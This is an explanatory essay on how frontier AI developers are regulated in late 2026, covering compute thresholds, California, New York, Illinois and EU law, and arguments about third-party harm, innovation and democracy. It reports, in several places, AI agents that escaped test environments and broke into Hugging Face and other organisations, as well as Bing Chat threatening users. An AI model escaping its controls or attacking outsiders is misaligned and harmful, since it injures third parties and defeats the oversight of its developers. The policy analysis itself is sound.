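# Democratic regulation of frontier AI development and the role of public advocacy

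## Frontier AI developers and the rules they face in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model learns from a very broad body of text, images and other data, and can write software, answer medical questions or operate a computer, whereas older AI systems did a single job such as recognising faces. A leading model may be an ordinary one a year later. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), all American companies, train many of these models. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* lists the same five as the companies that a 2025 New York bill would cover. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. The term "developer" covers companies that train frontier AI, but not a bank or hospital that only buys access to a model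 or builds an application on one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's law makes the same distinction.

Binding rules written for frontier AI developers are recent, and three questions about them are in dispute. The first is whether legislatures, and agencies that answer to them, should make the rules or companies should make their own. The second is what campaigns by charities, unions and other citizens' groups add. The third is what an observer can infer about a developer's motives and likely conduct when it publicly supports a law or lobbies against it. The present rules require less than headlines often suggest, and these questions are hard to discuss without knowing what those requirements are.

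### How a law picks out the frontier

Legislators cannot simply write "the most capable models" into a statute, because nobody could say in advance which models the words cover. They use a stand-in: the amount of computation that goes into training. California's law of 2025, SB 53, sets the line at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and New York and Illinois have adopted the same number. A common rule of thumb shows what that means. Training takes roughly six operations for every parameter in the model (a number that training adjusts) and every token of data (a fragment of a word), so

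operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over SB 53's threshold of 10^26. The total also includes the computation that a developer spends on later fine-tuning and other material modifications, according to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025).

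Compute is a practical test for deciding which developers the law covers. SB 53 directs a state department to review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether a developer can know before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two, since a company budgets for a training run before starting it but only learns afterwards what the model can do. It does less well on verification because outsiders often have to estimate how much compute a developer used.

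Compute thresholds also measure the computation used to train a model rather than the harm it can do. If engineers find a way to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in the statute, finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

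The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. But the European Commission may also designate a model below that threshold, and a company whose model exceeds it may argue that the model does not carry systemic risk.

The American laws add a second test, company revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year, and most of the heavier duties apply only to this group. The threshold is meant to spare small firms the paperwork, but it also exempts a laboratory with billions in investment and few sales from those duties, however powerful its model. The basic duties still apply to such a laboratory. New York originally defined its large developers by compute and switched to revenue in 2026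 to match California, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes.

### What can bind a developer

A statute is the most direct constraint because a legislature writes the duty and a court can enforce it. Legislatures often leave the details to an agency. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives rule-making authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). An agency can change its rules faster than a legislature can amend a law, which matters because AI develops quickly.

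Liability law lets people who have been harmed sue for damages, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care even where no rule tells them what to do. California is now testing this approach against OpenAI. The state's lawsuit alleges that hundreds of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). The allegations are unproven, and a court has yet to decide how far existing law makes a developer liable for what its agents do.

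As a large customer, a government can use contracts to require safeguards without passing a general law, by refusing to buy AI systems that lack them. In March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to protect civil rights and privacy when they buy AI, as he notes in California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Contracts can also limit a developer's legal obligations, since SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

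Developers also set rules for themselves. Before any law required it, the major developers began publishing frontier AI frameworks, which set out how a company tests its models for catastrophic dangers and what it will do about them. Each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, but SB 53 gave these frameworks legal force.

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using them inside the company. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The statute doesn't specify how safe a model must be, so the company chooses the level of protection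 and California holds it to that choice. A drawback is that a developer that makes precise, demanding promises has more to violate than one that makes vague promises.

### Disclosure, audit, licence, ban

Transparency duties, audit duties, licences and bans differ in who judges the evidence about a model's safety and whether the developer may release the model in the meantime. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A transparency duty requires the company to publish that promise and a summary of the results, and makes it illegal to hide or misstate them. An audit duty requires an outsider to check the company's records to see whether the tests took place as promised. A licence would stop the company from releasing the model until a public authority had accepted the results, as a medicines regulator must approve a drug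 before sale. A ban would prohibit the release whatever the results.

Nearly all the American rules for frontier developers are transparency duties. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Besides the framework, SB 53 requires developers to issue a report with each new frontier model and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They must also report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects staff who work on these risks and report dangers to the authorities.

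SB 53 requires developers to report few incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in at another company that hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage would therefore usually trigger no report, unless the model had also deceived its own developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and had materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also criticises the high threshold, and in his September 2026 order Newsom asked for a wider definition that would cover the recent hacking incidents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records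 law, and citizens will see only anonymised totals once a year.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law, and the first to require independent audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the act's framework requirements (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended. That is partly right, but auditors will still largely check a company against a framework it wrote itself, so a company with a weak framework could well get a clean audit.

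California's two AI auditing laws of September 2026 do not require developers to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls that law's framework voluntary. Developers do have a legal incentive to get an audit under SB 813, because it is relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from a model. Only auditors will need the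 state's permission to operate. From 2029 they must register before selling covered AI audits in California, a date that Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) also gives.

No American state licenses frontier models or bans them. New York came closest with the 2025 form of its RAISE Act, which, according to MultiState, would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a guide to the final version, does not list such a prohibition among the main duties. The law still requires disclosure, backed by fairly substantial state oversight. Large developers must register with the state, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help officials review their safety frameworks. The attorney general has also created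 a unit to lead enforcement.

European law is stricter in substance. The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and document how it does so. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and as a last resort it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can do this only after the company has put the model on sale, so the Act is not a licensing system either.

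### The rules in one place

As of early December 2026, only the first two laws below bind developers. The reporting deadline listed for Illinois comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, not from the statute.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | From when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; more duties for models with systemic risk | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for systemic risk also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026; older models by August 2, 2027 | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |
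| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Model reports, incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a framework | January 1, 2026 | AGORA |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that seek state designation to assess AI | Proof of expertise and independence, annual reports; no duty on developers | January 1, 2027; criteria due by May 1, 2027 | Sen. Jerry McNerney's office; State of California |
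| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check AI compliance with state law | Registration, independence, content of audit reports; no duty on developers to have an audit | Registry due by December 1, 2027; no unregistered audits from January 1, 2029 | Mondaq; State of California |
| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | Model reports, incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also publish a framework and register | January 1, 2027 | National Law Review |
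| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | Model reports, incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also publish a framework and have an annual independent audit | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | Morrison Foerster; Carahsoft |

The penalties are small relative to the companies' size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer it classes as "large". According to Morrison Foerster, the amendment that introduced New York's revenue test also cut the state's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. The European Union can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in sales could be fined up to $600 million.

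The state laws nonetheless apply to any developer that offers its models to users in New York or California, wherever it has its offices. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) argues that the three states have together created a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting.

### What is still only a proposal

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), a September article in Random Lengths News, reports that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. The article appears to reprint material from the governor's office, which has a political quarrel with Washington. But *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a November survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also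 found that federal rules for frontier models were still at the stage of bills and outlines. Among the bills it covers, the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June with bipartisan support, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

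Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump, who has rejected calls for new AI regulation, remains in office. On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, including how far it would displace state law, and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

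California may move sooner. In November the state published recommendations that would go beyond disclosure (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards, and it would require independent testing throughout training and deployment. Officials could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

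None of these proposals is law. Newsom wanted the legislature to act before he leaves office, and he plans an order to prepare state agencies for the new rules before they pass (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). But every pending bill expired when the legislative session ended on November 30. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), legislative expert Chris Micheli thought a special session in December was unlikely and expected the question to pass to the new legislature and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office on January 4, 2027.

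## The argument that frontier AI needs public rules

The main argument for binding rules on frontier AI concerns harm to third parties. Governments have long used arguments of the same form to justify limits on pollution. It has three premises:

1. Developing frontier AI imposes serious risks on people outside the company.
2. Developers left to themselves take too little care to reduce those risks.
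3. Public rules can do better at an acceptable cost.

Therefore legislatures, or agencies that answer to them, should make binding rules for frontier AI developers.

A critic needs to refute only one premise to resist the conclusion. Some think the dangers are speculative, some trust companies to manage them, and others accept the first two premises but doubt that a government would improve matters. The argument also leaves open which rules to make. The third premise depends heavily on that choice, because a duty to publish test results is much less burdensome than a licensing requirement.

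### Risks to people outside the company

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on these risks, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, but some of the harms it describes are already happening. Criminals use AI systems for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and both criminal groups and state-associated attackers use them in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The victims of AI-assisted attacks need not be the developer's customers, and they never agreed to the risk.

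The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. This is weaker than evidence that the models would help, and it is still hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment holds attackers back. On loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities.

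In the summer of 2026 two developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, also reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

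These incidents are good evidence for the first premise because the harm reached outsiders before any release. Customers who avoid unsafe products cannot protect anyone from a model still in testing. The incidents are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it identified them, so this was not loss of control in the sense above, and the damage seems to have fallen short of SB 53's definition of catastrophe.

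A sceptic can fairly ask how much AI adds to dangers that computers already posed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the investor Martin Casado, who does not want to depart from existing regulation until people understand this "marginal risk". It also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. The marginal risk is unknown for biological weapons, but AI added all of the harm in the attack on Hugging Face, which would not have happened without the agents. The first premise can also be true even if nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. It looks well supported for cyberattacks, plausible for biological weapons and unsettled for loss of control.

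### Why a developer may take too little care

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. An AI company that pays the full price of precautions, but would bear only part of the harm they prevent, will tend to spend too little on them.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model ready. If a developer delays its release for more testing, it loses 10 in sales and cuts the expected harm to everyone by 30. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so 30 could be a 1% chance of losing 3,000. Each developer bears a tenth of any harm, through lawsuits, damage to its reputation and so on.

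| | Developer A | Developer B | Everyone else | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A delays | −7 | +3 | +24 | +20 |
| Both delay | −4 | −4 | +48 | +40 |

If A delays alone, it loses 10 and avoids 3 in harm to itself, so it is 7 worse off, while society gains a net 20. If both developers delay, each avoids 6 in harm, 3 from its own delay and 3 from the other's, but still ends up 4 worse off. This example therefore differs from the prisoner's dilemma that people often use to describe the AI race, in which both sides would gain by holding back together if they could trust each other. An industry pact fails here even between perfectly trustworthy developers, because 48 of the 60 in prevented harm would have fallen on people outside the pact.

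Liability law could solve the problem by raising *s*, the share of harm that a developer bears. Delaying alone is worthwhile for a developer when 30*s* is at least 10, so *s* must be at least one third. In a pact of two, each developer benefits from both delays, so 60*s* must be at least 10, and a share of one sixth is enough. At those shares, liability would make a rule requiring the delay unnecessary.

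The one-sixth figure assumes that each developer also bears a sixth of the harm from its rival's model, but a court would normally make a company pay only for harm its own product caused. If A still bore a tenth of the harm from B's model, A would join the pact only once it bore 7/30, or about 23%, of the harm from its own model.

Whether real liability comes near these levels is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues note that victims often cannot trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that the developer, the companies that build and deploy applications, and the user share responsibility. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may settle some of these questions for AI agents. Courts also cannot make a company pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so beyond that limit, it pays for a smaller share of the harm as the disaster grows.

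The example leaves out competition. Suppose half the cost of delay comes from customers switching to the rival. When both developers delay, neither loses those customers, so delay costs each only 5 and saves it 6, leaving it 1 ahead. A pact would now benefit both. But a developer that broke it would still gain at least 3 from the other's delay, at no cost, so each has a reason to cheat. This version is a prisoner's dilemma, and an enforceable agreement between the companies could solve it. The industry's need for help from the state therefore depends partly on why delay is expensive.

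Some evidence suggests that real developers face such pressures. Bengio and colleagues find that companies that hold a model back for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious ones. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. However, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and developers chose to add the extra safeguards against biological misuse. The second premise claims only that developers take too little care, which can be true even if they take a lot.

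Nobody outside the companies can measure the shortfall, because developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves, so the premise rests more on reasoning about incentives than on data. A critic could reject it by showing that developers already bear a large share of the harm, for example because a single disaster would ruin them. This is hard to believe for moderate harms spread over many strangers.

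### What regulators know and how fast they act

Even if companies do too little, governments would not necessarily do better. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that they usually do worse. He traces a pattern from the printing press through the elevator to ChatGPT, in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that good central decisions require local and changing knowledge that no central authority can collect. Legislators must therefore guess where a technology is going and end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized".

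Mistakes of this kind can last. Dickinson argues that the procedures for making and changing rules have become so burdensome that agencies avoid updating their rules and rely instead on guidance and informal enforcement, which the public can't scrutinise as well. He also expects the largest companies to shape the rules to their own advantage. He would prefer to use the laws governing contracts, compensation for injury and criminal penalties, which apply to everyone and which judges adapt to new technologies case by case.

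The complaint about speed is sound. Bengio and colleagues observe that leading AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Compute thresholds are already an example, because developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it use more computation each time it runs, which a threshold based on training compute may miss. Annual reviews and rule-making by agencies can reduce the problem, but only if they lead to changes.

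General law has the same weaknesses. A judge has to understand the technology, usually with only the evidence that two parties bring to a single case. Courts also mostly act after someone has suffered harm, which is too late if money cannot repair the harm. In the example above, liability works only if developers bear a third of the harm.

The knowledge problem is most serious for rules that prescribe how to make a model safe, since nobody yet knows a reliable way to do it. It is much less serious for disclosure duties, which require developers to share what they know with the regulator. SB 53 largely avoids the problem by letting developers decide the level of protection.

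### The cost to innovation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the assumption that safety rules must hold technology back, mostly with evidence from other industries. When Britain's financial regulator let selected firms test products under supervision, those firms raised 15% more funding. In the United States, the drug regulator's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress introduced user fees and further reforms. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology much more to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration policy than to digital regulation.

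Abiri accepts that bad rules burden companies. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. In AI, Chinese regulators held back a chatbot from the technology company Baidu for about six months while they completed a security assessment, although most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardized.

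This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than his claim that well-designed regulation can deliver both safety and innovation. A supervised trial helps the firms admitted to it, so its success is weak evidence about the burden of a licence that every developer must obtain. Faster drug reviews show that a well-funded regulator with deadlines causes less delay, but a wait of 9.9 months would still be very long in AI.

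In the example, society gains 40 if a rule makes both developers delay, so the rule is worthwhile as long as its burdens, including paperwork and the benefits users lose while they wait, total less than 40. Someone who expects the next model to speed up medical research will place a high value on those lost benefits. American transparency laws probably cost a small fraction of what they could save if they prevented even one serious accident, but a licence that delayed every frontier model could cancel out the whole gain.

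### Rivals abroad

A country that slows its own developers may give the lead to one that doesn't. American politicians and companies usually have China in mind. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

Abiri considers whether giving up regulation would improve national security, as the objection assumes. He argues that it would only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

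He cites Stanford University's AI Index on whether a lead lasts. On a public leaderboard of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and nearly twelve times the private investment. Techniques spread through published research, openly released models and researchers who change jobs, and efficiency gains let latecomers catch up cheaply.

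Those figures are old for this field, and a chatbot leaderboard may not show larger gaps on harder tasks. The figures also support an argument against delay, because if a rival is only months behind, a delay of a few months is enough to lose the lead. Abiri would answer that a lead so easily lost isn't worth much. But a short lead could become a lasting one if AI systems began to speed up AI research, which Bengio and colleagues consider plausible before 2030. Abiri's argument is weakest in that scenario, the one that worries many people who want to race.

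China also regulates AI, so the claim that rules would hamper only one side is wrong as it stands. Since 2023, developers there have had to file their algorithms with the state and pass security assessments. However, these rules mostly concern political content, and Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft. They give little assurance that Chinese developers would match an American delay for safety.

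On the last condition, Abiri argues that unregulated speed makes a country less secure, first by leaving it more exposed to cyberattacks and machine-made propaganda, later by putting biological weapons within reach of more people, and eventually by leading to systems that nobody can control. How much a rule helps depends largely on whose model would do the damage. If a foreign developer releases an equally dangerous model during the delay in the example, the delay may prevent far less than 30 of harm, and if it prevents less than 10, society is worse off. A rule that stops a developer's agents from breaking into other companies during tests still prevents harm, because a foreign rival would not have caused that harm instead. Rivalry is therefore a strong objection to a long delay by one country alone, but a weak one to rules on security, testing and incident reporting.

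### Whether evidence should come first

AI is changing faster than evidence about its risks can accumulate. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma," in which governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait.

Bommasani and colleagues argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that if policymakers want to pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard". They set out four milestones: a classification of the ways AI creates risk, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to circumstances. There is sense in this, because a government that bans the wrong thing bears the burden of the ban and remains exposed to the danger.

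Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence can stop the evidence from ever appearing. Developers hold much of it and decide what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because a document showing that they knew of a risk can lose them a lawsuit. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on a kind of disaster that has never happened. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited such gaps for decades by calling for more research when governments proposed to act.

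Casper and colleagues' solution depends on the kind of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a certain use. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and find that, as of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only a government institute for AI safety. The state laws passed since then include several others, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

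The comparison with tobacco shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but it does not show that this is happening here. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 2024 article's seventeen signatories had industry ties that it did not disclose, and that a later note mentioned unlisted affiliations without naming them. This information is relevant to readers, but it does not affect the argument itself.

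The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard of evidence only to rules that commit a government heavily. They also call for a registry and incident reporting, though they don't say what part regulators should play. Both Bommasani and Casper belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The evidence-first objection is now weak against reporting duties, but it still has considerable force against licences and bans, where critics can reasonably ask for better evidence than anyone has yet produced.

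### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Even a rule that every company obeys can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen, using a game between a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening.

In a simple version, the developer brings the model to a safety level *x*, at a cost of *x*². The specialist then raises it to a final level *y*, at a cost of (*y* − *x*)². Safer products sell better, so revenue equals *y*, and here the companies split it equally:

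developer's profit = *y*/2 − *x*²

specialist's profit = *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)²

Without regulation, the specialist finds it profitable to add 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. The developer's best choice is also 0.25. The product's safety level is therefore 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must meet the requirement anyway. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist does all the safety work and earns 0.0049, barely enough to stay in the market. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

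The loss in safety can be larger, because with these numbers any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety to exactly that minimum. Below 0.375, the developer does better by investing as before, so the rule changes nothing. A minimum of 0.5 or more cannot backfire, since it is at least as strict as the level the companies would have chosen without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum on the specialist alone will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They also find this effect in simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

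Suitable minimums for both companies have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than it would without any rule. The companies could not achieve this with a simple promise, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would profit by doing less than it had agreed. A law removes that temptation, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation.

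These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety is a single number the regulator can measure, companies comply exactly, costs rise with the square of the effort, and customers pay more for a safer product. The model also leaves out harm to third parties, which is the starting point of the argument for public rules. If that harm is counted, even the unregulated level of 0.5 may be far too low, and the rules needed to correct it may well cost the companies money.

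The backfiring result is a reason to be careful about where a law places duties. The American frontier laws place them on developers, so the result does not apply to these laws. It could apply to a policy that regulated only the uses of AI, and not the underlying models, if the standards were weak.

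## What makes regulation democratic

The argument from harm to third parties does not require democracy. A commission of unelected engineers could write the rules, and if it wrote them well, outsiders would be just as safe. China's government also makes binding rules for AI developers, and Chinese citizens cannot vote it out of office. "Democratic" therefore has to add something to "public", and in debates about AI the word has four senses:

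- Authorisation: elected representatives made the rule, or gave an agency the power to make it.
- Participation: people whom the rule affects took part in making it, for example at hearings or on a citizens' panel.
- Responsiveness: the rule matches what most people want.
- Accountability: the rule-makers have to give reasons, and other people can challenge the rule and get it changed.

A law can do well on one of these and badly on another. California's elected legislature passed SB 53, so the law is clearly authorised. Its accountability is weaker, because citizens see only anonymised yearly totals of incident reports and cannot easily judge whether officials enforce it. Similarly, a dictator who governs by opinion poll is responsive but not accountable, and a company that consults a million users allows wide participation but has no authorisation.

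Responsiveness to public opinion is an unreliable test of whether regulation is democratic, even if polls measure that opinion perfectly. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI systems can shape the preferences that regulation is supposed to follow. For example, someone who learns about AI from a chatbot may hold opinions that a regulated company's product helped form.

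Authorisation and accountability together are a sensible minimum for democratic regulation, because without them citizens have no reliable way to remove a bad rule or the people responsible for it. Participation and responsiveness can make a rule more democratic, but they cannot replace authorisation or accountability.

### What companies mean by "democratising AI"

AI companies that promise to democratise AI are usually talking about access. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four goals called democratisation: letting more people use AI, letting more people help build it, spreading the profits, and spreading influence over decisions about its use, development and release. They call the last goal the democratisation of governance and give it precedence, because whether wider access is good depends on the interests and values of the people it will affect.

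Democratising access to AI can conflict with democratising its governance. Software that discovers drugs can also discover toxins, and few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it directly. If the public chose to restrict such software, its governance would become more democratic even though fewer people could use it.

The conflict is sharpest when a company publishes a model for anyone to download. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended this practice as an alternative to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Publication does spread power over a model, but the company that decides whether to publish is also unelected. Accountability depends on being able to reverse a decision, and a company cannot take back a model once it is public. In 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model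 only to approved researchers, and someone leaked it about a week later.

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue that the public should decide whether companies may pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. By AGI they mean, roughly, a system that performs any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. They give three reasons: AGI would transform everyone's life, societies can choose whether it arrives, as they have held back human cloning, and a company's board cannot represent everyone affected. They conclude that letting a few companies make the choice alone is "self-evidently undemocratic".

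AGI development isn't clearly undemocratic just because no legislature approved it. Companies introduced cars and smartphones without a vote, and a legislature that could ban AGI research but doesn't has arguably permitted it. The best reply is that inaction counts as permission only if the legislature understands what it is permitting and can still change its mind. Both conditions are doubtful for frontier AI, because developers hold much of the evidence about their models and some consequences may be irreversible. This reply supports disclosure rules and a power to intervene, but it doesn't show that a legislature must approve each project in advance.

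### Why the public should have a say

Seger and colleagues put governance first because, they argue, people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them, and decisions about frontier AI seriously affect nearly everyone. This is a version of the affectedness argument.

As it stands, the principle covers too much. A new supermarket can ruin the grocer next door, but few people think the grocer should have a veto. Defenders can restrict the principle to grave dangers that people can't avoid through their own choices. It then covers a model whose agents might break into a hospital's computers, but perhaps not one that takes work from illustrators. The principle also leaves open how large a say people should have, and voting for the legislature may be enough.

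A stricter argument holds that nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their consent. Taken literally, this would give each of eight billion people a veto over frontier AI, and over driving and power stations too. Voting does not supply that consent, since the losing side has refused it. Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) proposes a more workable condition, under which the risk must be part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most drivers are also pedestrians and nearly everyone benefits from roads. It's not clear that frontier AI meets this condition, because much of the profit goes to a few companies while AI-enabled attacks can harm people who never use those companies' products. Compensation and taxes could help meet it as much as safety rules could, so the consent argument supports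 fair terms more than any particular voting procedure.

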